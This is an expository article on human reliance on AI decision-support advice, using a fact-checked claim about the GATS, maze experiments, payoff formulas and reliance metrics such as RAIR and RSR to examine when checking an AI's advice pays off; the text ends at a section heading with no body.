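# Explanation and Verification in AI Decision Support: Design Trade-offs for Human Users

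## What does an AI decision-support workflow ask of its user?

In AI decision support, an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan next to a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and a fact-checker receives a verdict on a claim. The designers of these systems choose the model, what the person sees besides the answer, and which judgments the person has to make before closing the case. Each added piece of information or required judgment may help the person notice a wrong answer, but it also takes time and attention that could go to another case.

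Advice is the answer or recommendation that the AI system gives. The workflow is the order in which the person sees the case, the advice and any supporting material, together with the judgments they have to make. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the basic workflow, in which the AI system recommends an answer to a single case and the person then decides using the case, the recommendation and the explanation, if there is one.

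### A claim about a trade agreement

An example is the claim that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty extending the multilateral trading system to services, and that all World Trade Organization (WTO) members are parties to it. The multilateral trading system is the body of common trade rules that the WTO administers. Before the GATS took effect in January 1995, no multilateral agreement covered trade in services.

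*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on multi-step fact-checking in which an AI system split a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) into three sub-facts: the GATS is a treaty, its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and all WTO members are parties to it. The claim is true only if all three sub-facts are true. They are, so the system's verdict of "true" was correct. A fact-checker who gets the same verdict at work has no answer key to compare it with.

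She can err through overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. It would be overreliance if one WTO member had stayed outside the GATS and she approved the claim because the system had approved it. In this case the sentence is true, so striking it out because "all members" sounds too sweeping would be underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which depends on discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure these behaviours, distinguishes appropriate reliance from mere compliance. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results without discriminating.

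Fok and Weld object that these definitions judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI system is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the system when in doubt is sensible, but on the rare occasions when the system is wrong, deferring counts as overreliance under these definitions. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. Their objection is stronger for judging whether one fact-checker behaved reasonably than for judging whether a workflow helps, since a workflow that lets people catch errors should reduce the wrong answers they accept without a matching rise in the right answers they reject.

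An AI decision-support workflow also demands mental effort from its user. This is called cognitive load, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. He and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

### Five ways to deliver the same verdict

The simplest workflow shows the fact-checker only the claim and the word "true", which gives her nothing new to check. She can compare the verdict with what she already knows about trade law, or recall how often the system has been right before, but she can't tell from that record whether it is wrong this time. Reading the verdict takes a second, and her only judgment is whether to accept it. Verification, a person's own check of whether a particular piece of advice is correct, would require her to research the claim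 from scratch, in which case the AI system would have saved her no work.

A second design adds an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that accounts for the AI's advice. It may be highlighted words, a list of influential factors or a written reason. With a language model, it may also be a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text the model produces on the way to its answer, which can run to pages. Suppose the fact-checker gets a one-sentence explanation: the GATS came out of the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, and any country that joins the WTO accepts it. She can now check whether the reason is coherent, whether it covers both halves of the claim and whether any of it conflicts with what she knows.

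The reason adds little reading, but judging it is harder than it looks. Fok and Weld point out that a system can give a credible reason for a wrong answer or a faulty reason for a right one. In the second case, a reader who spots the fault may reject good advice. If the sentence above had named the wrong round of negotiations, for example, the claim about the GATS would still be true. And a fact-checker who does not know the rules for joining the WTO cannot test the most important part of the reason, so she has to take it on trust along with the verdict.

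Both of these are one-step workflows, in which the person judges the whole question at once. In a multi-step workflow, she judges its parts in turn before making the final decision, so the fact-checker would see the three sub-facts one after another. This helps her locate a problem, since she can reject one sub-fact while accepting the others, and concentrate on the ones she doubts. There is little doubt that the GATS is a treaty, but the third sub-fact could much more easily be wrong. Zawya's *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession* puts the organisation's membership at 166, and a single non-party among them would make the whole claim false.

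The user must judge each of the three sub-facts and then the claim as a whole. She must also judge whether the sub-facts add up to the original claim, a step she could easily miss. If the system had dropped the word "all" from the third sub-fact, she could confirm every sub-fact without ever examining the riskiest word in the claim. Splitting a claim also supplies no new facts. When a sub-fact is marked only "true", she has a smaller question to answer but no more information to answer it with than a bare verdict on the whole claim gave her.

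Source documents fill that gap by providing evidence about the case itself, which a person can judge without trusting the AI. For this claim, the quickest source is the WTO's introduction to the agreement, *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013). According to its opening lines, the negotiations were meant to extend the trading system to services, and all WTO members are signatories. These lines support the claim but don't fully settle it, because the text dates from January 2013 and the WTO has admitted members since.

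A careful fact-checker would therefore go on to the founding treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Article II makes the agreements in Annexes 1, 2 and 3 binding on all members, and Article XII applies a new member's accession to those agreements as well. This settles the matter for late joiners only if the reader knows that the GATS is in Annex 1B, since the agreements in Annex 4 bind only the members that have accepted them. The European Commission's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* contains the third sub-fact word for word, so she can match it at a glance. But the identical wording may mean that the page and the claim share an origin, in which case the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

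Documents let her test the answer itself, but they require the most reading. She has to find the relevant passage, weigh the source's authority and date, and connect the legal wording to the wording of the claim. He and colleagues supplied three documents for each sub-fact, so a sentence with three sub-facts would come with nine documents. If the AI system also picked the documents, she depends on its selection, and nothing on the screen will alert her to a contrary source that the search missed.

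In the fifth arrangement, the fact-checker records her own answer before she sees the AI verdict. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people think before they can see or accept advice. She can then compare the verdict with a judgment it did not influence, and use disagreements to identify claims that deserve a second look. But she has to judge every claim herself, including the many on which she would otherwise have accepted correct advice within seconds. The comparison is also less useful when she has little relevant knowledge or evidence. If she knows no trade law and has only the claim in front of her, her first answer is a guess, which gives her little reason to doubt a verdict that differs from it.

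Designers can combine these arrangements, and the user must then meet the demands of each. A fact-checker might read documents on each of three sub-facts, commit to an answer on each and then on the whole claim, and only then see the AI's verdict and its answers on the sub-facts.

### Seeing how the system works and testing its answer

Transparency lets a person see how a system works, while verifiability lets them test a particular answer. He et al. make the same distinction, treating transparency as a property of the AI system and associating verifiability with a specific piece of advice. The two are easy to confuse because designers often present both in the same on-screen panel.

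Explaining a model's verdict can be very different from helping a user verify it, as the GATS claim shows. A display that highlights "treaty" and "members" as the words that most influenced the verdict may accurately show how the model works, but it has no bearing on whether any country is a party to the agreement. A user can nearly settle the claim by reading the text of Article II, which reveals nothing about the model.

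Explanations are often expected to be faithful, meaning that they accurately represent the reasoning behind the model's output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They give the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Printing all the weights would give some insight into how the model reached its output, but no one could use them to establish whether the output was correct. An explanation composed after the fact can still help the reader if it leads her to something she can test. If a model produced "true" from patterns in its training text and then cited Article II, the citation would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but the fact-checker could still look up the article.

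Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help a person learn over time what a system is good at, and that explanations have other users, such as developers looking for faults in a model or auditors checking legal compliance. These needs are broader than that of a fact-checker assessing a single claim.

Some material both explains a model's answer and lets the reader check it. In the system that He and colleagues built, the model judged each sub-fact using the same documents that people read. Readers could therefore see what the model had worked from and test its answer against the text. The list of sub-facts showed how the system reached its verdict, but readers needed the documents to check whether each step was right.

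### From cockpits to language models

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, is older than AI. Researchers in aviation first described it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an influential definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow an automated instruction that is wrong. On a fact-checking desk, an editor could skip a false claim because the software did not flag it, or publish one because the software marked it true.

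The research moved from aviation into medicine, where software was beginning to advise clinicians on matters such as prescribing. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the field in *Automation bias*, focusing on the new errors that such software can introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) gives the example of a clinician verifying the software's advice by opening a drug reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the concept of automation bias to AI-assisted decisions. According to the report, the bias arises because people prefer mental shortcuts, overlook cues that signal an error, and may regard the system's judgment as better than their own.

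Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many models returned a label or a score that no one could interpret, so researchers built models simple enough to read directly. They also developed methods such as LIME and SHAP, which approximate after the fact how much each feature of a case contributed to a complex model's output. They hoped that people who could see the reasons would know when to trust the advice. According to Fok and Weld, however, most of this work aimed to produce interpretable models or faithful explanations rather than to help a person check a particular answer, and few of the resulting explanations helped with that.

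Language models then made explanations much easier to produce. A feature-based method gives highlighted words or a short list of factors. A language model can add paragraphs of reasons to any answer and, when its developers connect it to a search system, source documents too. People still can't read explanations any faster than before.

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the underlying output warrants. It calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on language models in infectious-disease consultation, connects automation bias with confabulation, the production of false statements in convincing text. Readers who defer to the system easily overlook these statements. A page of confident reasoning about the GATS may contain a dozen further claims about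 negotiating rounds, annexes and accession rules, and the fact-checker would have to verify each one before she could rely on the reasoning.

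## When is checking the AI's advice worth the effort?

Whether checking the AI's advice is worth the effort depends on how much work the check takes compared with doing the task from scratch, and on how well it separates right advice from wrong. A fact-checker who has to verify a dozen extra claims before she can trust a page of the AI's reasoning might do better to research the original claim herself.

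### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They use "improves" to mean complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system says whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit. If it says only "yes", a person must solve the maze herself, trust the answer or ignore it. If the system also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding the route may take an exhaustive search, but the time needed to check it depends only on the route's length.

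Even a poor system can be useful under these conditions, because the person keeps the correct answers and redoes the rest. Fok and Weld imagine an image task with 1,000 possible labels, on which the AI is right 10% of the time and a person called Avery is right 80% of the time. If Avery can tell perfectly when the AI is right, Avery accepts those answers, solves the other 90% of cases alone and gets 82% right overall.

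Some answers are easy to confirm but hard to refute. A legal route proves that there is a way out of the maze, but a route that runs through a wall does not prove that there is none. A small change to the question can also make a route unhelpful for checking the answer. If the person has to say which of three exits is nearest, she learns little about the other two from a route to one of them. Fok and Weld conjecture that she would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

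Whether an explanation lets the reader check an AI system's answer depends on the task, not just on the explanation's format. Suppose the system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the city. The reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. But if the system labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the whole review to discover that it ends by calling the film terrible, and reading the review was the task in the first place. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on circumstances that nobody has recorded. Fok and Weld think that the tasks researchers usually study, such as predicting reoffending or spotting fake reviews, rarely allow the kind of check that a maze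 does.

Part of this idea comes from research on human groups. A group can often solve a mathematical puzzle if one member has the right answer, because that member can demonstrate it to the others. The others need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. No one can give such a demonstration on a question of taste or judgment.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The human-AI team achieved complementary performance in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the 24 without them. In those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The split is striking, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and the tasks differed in many other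 ways. The studies date from 2023 or earlier, and most tested highlighted factors rather than the long written reasons that language models now produce.

### The price of checking a maze

People who are able to check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance as a choice between engaging with the task, by solving it or verifying the advice, and simply accepting the advice. Accepting saves almost all the time and mental effort that engaging takes, but it lets some wrong answers through. On this account, people lean towards whichever strategy seems to offer the better balance of effort and accuracy, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it greatly reduces the time and effort needed to engage.

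Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because using them took about as much effort as doing the task. Adding up the calories in an AI's list of ingredients, for instance, is hardly easier than guessing the calories in a photographed meal. Cognitive forcing fits this account, since it increases the effort of accepting the AI's advice without checking it.

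The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find the true exit of each maze from four possible ones. They simulated the AI and set it to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The AI's explanation was a highlighted route, which crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

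Study 1 varied the size of the maze. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the route. Without the route, overreliance was higher on 25-by-25 mazes than on 10-by-10 ones. Adding the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on 50-by-50 mazes. The estimated reduction on these largest mazes was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. On the smallest mazes it was 0.16, with an interval extending well below and well above zero. These estimates are on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. Participants with the route also got more of the largest mazes right, which matters because people can reduce overreliance just by rejecting more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

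In another study, participants saw the same route as a written list of steps (left, up, right, and so on). Overreliance was 1.63 higher with the list than with the highlighted route on both medium and large mazes, and the list did no better than the answer alone. Both explanations contained the same information, so the difference most likely came from the effort of matching the words to the maze.

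In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. This is a very small group, and a real system that could recognise the illegal step would presumably correct its answer instead of colouring the route.

The last two studies looked at rewards. In the first, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate. In the second, 76 people chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with the answer and a route. They gave up about 17 credits more for the route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

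Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the words that contained the AI's answer. They stopped early because any effect appeared to be small. Lengthening the text from one paragraph to five had barely made the task harder, since many participants skimmed for key words. The highlighted answers were easy to verify, but they were also easy to find unaided. So it seems that verification must take less effort than the task itself, as well as being possible.

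The mazes were a favourable test because each had one definite answer and required no expertise, and every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the error. The experiments show that people respond to how much effort a decisive check takes, but many decisions can't be checked decisively.

### When accepting weaker advice is rational

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the role of effort in a formula. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's advice or solves the case independently. A correct decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Solving also costs effort λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the expected payoffs are:

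- Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If solving a problem took no effort, a user would accept the AI's advice only when it was at least as likely to be right as she was. The effort of solving lowers this threshold. Suppose a right answer earns £1, a wrong one loses £1, and she values the effort of solving at 20p. The threshold then falls by 0.2/2, or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she gains by accepting advice that is right 72% of the time, even if she knows both figures exactly. Higher stakes shrink the gap between her accuracy and the threshold.

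Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, based on a comparison of probabilities rather than on whether a particular piece of advice turned out to be wrong. Accepting advice without checking it may be a sensible use of a person's time if both the effort of checking and the consequences of an error fall on her. It becomes a problem when the effort is hers but the error would harm a patient or a borrower.

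Their remedy is a bonus for solving a case correctly without accepting the advice. In the model, the bias disappears when the bonus equals λ/P_H, which is 25p in the example above. They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's label and confidence, and could either accept the label or go to another screen to choose one themselves. Three groups of 60 worked under pay schemes with the same maximum payout.

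| Pay scheme | Took the AI's label directly | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving any image correctly | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving correctly when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed what people clicked far more than they changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy differences as statistically significant, after giving more weight to participants whose scores were more precise. But the targeted bonus improved accuracy by only one point, a standardised difference of 0.09, which would normally be hard to tell from chance with two groups of 60. As the theory predicts, the gain was larger on images that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. However, scores varied so much between participants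 that this result also needs repeating.

Some of the fall in acceptance was also illusory, because participants could choose to solve an image and then enter the label the AI had just shown them. The rate of these matching answers was 45.4% with the flat bonus and 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these people will have reached the same answer independently, but several wrote that they had chosen to solve images to collect the money. People reported a higher cognitive load and completed fewer images under the targeted bonus than under the flat one.

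### How good does the checker have to be?

Holstein and colleagues' model leaves out the intermediate option of reading the AI's advice, testing it, and then keeping or rejecting it. For a decision with two options, arithmetic shows when testing the advice helps. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, d the rate at which the checker rejects wrong advice, and f the rate at which the checker rejects right advice.

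Someone who accepts everything is right with probability p. Checking adds a correct answer each time the person rejects wrong advice, because the other option must then be right. This happens in a share (1 − p)d of all cases. Checking loses a correct answer each time she rejects right advice, which happens in a share pf. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − p)d − pf

and checking improves it only if

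d/f > p/(1 − p)

The left side measures the checker's discrimination, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right.

A checker who catches half of all wrong advice and rejects a tenth of right advice has d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. In 1,000 cases with p = 0.7, the AI makes 300 errors. She corrects 150 of them but spoils 70 of the 700 right answers, so accuracy rises by 8 points, to 78%. With the same skill and p = 0.95, she corrects 25 of the AI's 50 errors but spoils 95 right answers, so accuracy falls by 7 points, to 88%. She breaks even when the AI is right about 83% of the time. To improve accuracy at p = 0.95 while still catching half the errors, she would have to reject less than about 2.6% of the right answers. A review step that helped with an early version of a system can therefore lower accuracy after the system improves.

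Verifiability matters because it changes d, the chance that a person catches a wrong answer, and f, the chance that they reject a right one. A person who traces a legal route through a maze has almost no reason to reject it, so f is close to zero and checking can improve on even a very accurate system. Explanations that people can't verify may worsen these rates, because a credible reason for a wrong answer lowers d and a faulty reason for a right answer raises f.

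With more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer, so the gain (1 − p)d must be multiplied by the probability that the person's replacement is correct. Avery catches all of the AI's errors, which make up 90% of the cases, but gains only 72 points because a fifth of Avery's own answers are wrong.

The value of p can also be the probability that a particular piece of advice is right, rather than the system's overall accuracy. If the system's confidence scores are reliable, the checker in the example could accept advice that is more than 83% likely to be right and examine the rest. The targeted bonus similarly directed effort towards images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

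Checking also takes time. Suppose a correct decision is worth £20 more than a wrong one. An 8-point gain in accuracy is then worth £1.60 per case. If the checker's time costs £20 an hour, a three-minute check costs £1 and is worth doing, but a six-minute check costs £2 and is not.

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. Let A be the harm from accepting wrong advice and B the harm from rejecting right advice. Leaving time aside, checking is worthwhile if

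(1 − p)dA > pfB

With p = 0.95 and the same checker, this becomes 0.025A > 0.095B, so checking reduces harm on average when A is more than 3.8 times B. Suppose an AI system reports that a scan shows no tumour, and missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up. If an unnecessary follow-up counts as 1 unit of harm, each check prevents 0.25 units on average and causes 0.095. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.155 units of effort per scan, even though it lowers accuracy from 95% to 88%.

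The advantage of checking disappears if the system reports a tumour. Wrongly rejecting that advice means missing the tumour, so B is now the larger harm. If p, d and f stay the same, each check prevents 0.025 units of harm and causes 0.95. A hospital might therefore ask for a second look at negative results and send positive ones straight to follow-up. It would need to know how accurate the system is on each kind of result, since an overall figure could hide a large difference.

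### Easy decisions and hard ones

The maze results suggest that explanations are most useful on difficult tasks. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the opposite. The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon, physician or professor. Everyone saw a simple statistical model's prediction, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The analysis used 14 biographies that the model got wrong and for which the most common answer among 12 volunteers had differed from the model's. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much participants disagreed about it when they had no AI advice.

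People accepted more wrong predictions as the biographies became harder. On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared on the hardest biographies. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was statistically significant (p-value = 0.039), but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers found no significant effect of the highlights when they tested easy, medium and hard biographies separately. The interaction was not significant for accuracy either.

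The two experiments define difficulty differently. A large maze takes a long time to solve but has one answer that anyone can recognise. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one profession seems to fit. Highlighting the word "patients" does little to help a reader who can't decide between physician and surgeon, but a reader who can already see that the person is a professor may notice that the highlights support the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, because people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to verify the advice against.

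In the arithmetic above, the highlights seem to have raised d on easy biographies. Their effect on f is unknown because Zhang and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the model was wrong. People with highlights might also have rejected more of its correct predictions. The highlights helped only with decisions that people could have made well by themselves. Zhang and colleagues think this could be useful in high-volume work such as moderating clear-cut online content, where a supervisor needs to spot a machine's obvious mistakes.

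### Do people really weigh costs and benefits?

People may not be this calculating. Few users know how accurate an AI system is on a given case, let alone how accurate they are themselves. Holstein and colleagues concede that biases and attitudes to risk may lead people away from the choices their model recommends. Fok and Weld cite evidence that an explanation can increase trust whatever its quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 91 people who answered a follow-up survey reported considering the AI's prediction to much the same extent on easy and hard cases, with or without highlights.

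Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that the weighing is subconscious and differs from person to person. Their account predicts only that people on average will check more when checking takes less effort or brings a larger reward. Nine of their eleven hypotheses held up, and it is hard to see why a 50-cent bonus would change a fixed bias towards accepting advice. But the account is rather flexible. If effort is subjective and the weighing is unconscious, a researcher can always explain a failed prediction by saying that the task was not hard enough, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did for both the medium mazes and the Wikipedia questions. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but they don't show that people weigh them correctly.

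Whether a check is worthwhile doesn't depend on how that debate ends, because the rates d and f describe what checkers do, whether they act from calculation, habit or bias. A manager who finds that her staff catch half of the AI's errors and reject a tenth of its right answers can work out whether to keep the review step, even if none of them can explain their decisions.

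## How do studies measure whether a workflow helped?

A manager can work out how many of the AI's errors her staff catch only if she knows which advice was wrong. At work she may not find out for months, if ever, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

### The usual experiment

A participant sees a case and records a first judgment. She then sees the AI's advice, along with any explanation or evidence the researchers want to test, and gives a final judgment. The researchers know the right answer to each case and decide in advance how often the AI will be wrong. They give different groups different workflows and compare the results. The design comes from older research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes that research, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor"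 and decides what to do with the advice.

The first judgment shows what the person would have answered without help. Some experiments leave it out and show the advice together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, focus on this arrangement because people at work often make no independent decision before the advice arrives, and because a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it. Asking for a first judgment is also a form of cognitive forcing, so participants may treat the advice more carefully than if they saw it from the start. But without a first judgment, researchers can't tell whether participants changed their minds. Of the 22 papers reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected a first judgment.

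### Two fact-checkers and 20 claims

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common measures. In words, they are:

- Team accuracy = right final answers / all cases
- Agreement = final answers that match the advice / all cases
- Switching = answers changed to match the advice / cases in which the first answer differed from the advice
- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
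- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their case-by-case definitions.

Suppose two fact-checkers, Ines and Paul, each judge the same 20 claims as true or false. The AI is right on 14 of them. Before seeing its advice, each is right on 9 of those 14 and on 3 of the other 6, so each would score 12 alone. Each disagrees with the AI on eight claims, five where the AI is right and three where it is wrong. They keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

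Ines switches to the AI's answer on four of the five claims where she should and on two of the three where she should not, so she ends with 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 right answers, the same as the AI alone. Paul switches on only three of the first five but keeps his right answer on all three of the others, so he ends with 9 + 3 + 3 = 15.

| Measure | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 14/20 | 15/20 |
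| Agreement | 18/20 | 15/20 |
| Switching | 6/8 | 3/8 |
| RAIR | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| RSR | 1/3 | 3/3 |

Ines agrees with the AI on 18 claims, but she had already given the same answer on 12 of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that agreement alone doesn't distinguish this coincidence from reliance. RAIR and RSR avoid the problem by counting only disagreements, but they leave out the three claims on which the person and the AI were both wrong, so Paul has a perfect RSR even though he accepted half of the AI's wrong answers.

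The same record gives d, the share of wrong advice that a checker rejects, and f, the share of right advice that the checker rejects. Ines rejects 1 of 6 wrong answers and 1 of 14 right ones, so her d/f is 14/6, or about 2.3. Her checking neither helps nor harms because this ratio equals the odds that the AI is right. Paul rejects 3 of 6 wrong answers and 2 of 14 right ones, so his ratio is 3.5, and he gains one correct answer overall.

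### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

Paul's extra right answer reflects better discrimination, but team accuracy can also rise when discrimination stays the same. A third fact-checker might start with the same 12 right answers and, when she disagrees with the AI, switch to its answer with probability s regardless of the claim. On average, she would correct 5s wrong answers and change 3s right answers to wrong ones, for an expected score of 12 + 2s. A design that raises s from 25% to 75% would raise her expected score from 12.5 to 13.5, although she would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people accept more advice can raise team accuracy in this way, even a long explanation that they don't read.

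Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker example. An AI system is correct 70% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong accept half of its advice, which makes them 50% accurate. Two different interventions each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they accept 90% of the advice, and the 10% they reject is all correct.

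*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the measured rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

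Researchers can show such a shift by reporting RAIR and RSR side by side. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in RSR was wide, from 1.0% to 24.6%. A single combined score could have hidden that people relied on the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

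### Grading the outcome or the strategy

RAIR and RSR measure outcome-graded reliance, since they depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld propose strategy-graded reliance instead, which depends on whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right.

They illustrate the difference with two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but the second defaults. Under outcome grading, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on the first and overrelied on the second, although she had no way to tell the applications apart. Under strategy grading, she gets the same mark for both.

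Outcome grading can also give two human-AI teams the same grade for reliance when their accuracy is very different. Avery, from the image-labelling example, gets 82% right with the AI's help. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches only 55% with the same system. They get the same grade because both accept the AI's answers exactly when those answers are right.

To grade a strategy, researchers have to estimate how likely the person and the AI were to be right, given what the person could have known. If she knows only the AI's past accuracy and her own, her best policy is either always to defer to the AI or never to defer, and neither policy can produce complementary performance. She can do better if she recognises the kinds of case on which the AI fails, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. She can also use the advice itself. For example,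 if the AI rarely raises false alarms, she can accept its alarms and examine only its all-clears.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build such estimates into their measure. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. They then compare four scores:

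- R₀, the baseline: the better of the person alone and the AI alone
- R, the benchmark: the rational decision-maker choosing case by case
- Rₘ: the rational decision-maker when she must side with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did, but can pick the best cases for it
- B: the real person's score with the AI

The distance between R and B has two parts, which they express as fractions of the possible gain over the baseline:

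Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. For Ines and Paul the baseline is 14. An ideal chooser would score 17, since both available answers are wrong on three claims. An ideal chooser who had to switch six times, as Ines did, could score 16. Ines scored 14, so 1/3 of the three-point gap between the baseline and the ideal score is reliance loss and 2/3 is discrimination loss. Paul scored 15, the best possible with his three switches, so his discrimination loss is zero and his reliance loss is 2/3. Paul would gain by accepting more advice, while Ines mainly needs help choosing which advice to accept.

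The ideal score of 17 is for a chooser who knows every answer in hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat such a score as an upper bound, which can make a person's discrimination look worse than it is because some errors may have been impossible to foresee. They also calculate a lower score by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group, and report that their conclusions held with that score too.

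Guo and colleagues applied the method to older experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law-school admission test. The human-AI teams had outperformed both the people and the AI alone, but explanations had added no significant gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept too much advice, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on it, which left almost no room for complementary performance.

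Later work gives more weight to the information each party has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if a person used it optimally. On this account, an AI system's score on a standard test reflects the value of its advice alone, but a user needs to know what the advice is worth combined with her own information. The method in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimates how much useful information each party has left unused. A hospital could use such an estimate to decide whether its doctors need a different model or a better way of using the one they have.

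### Proxy tasks and preferences

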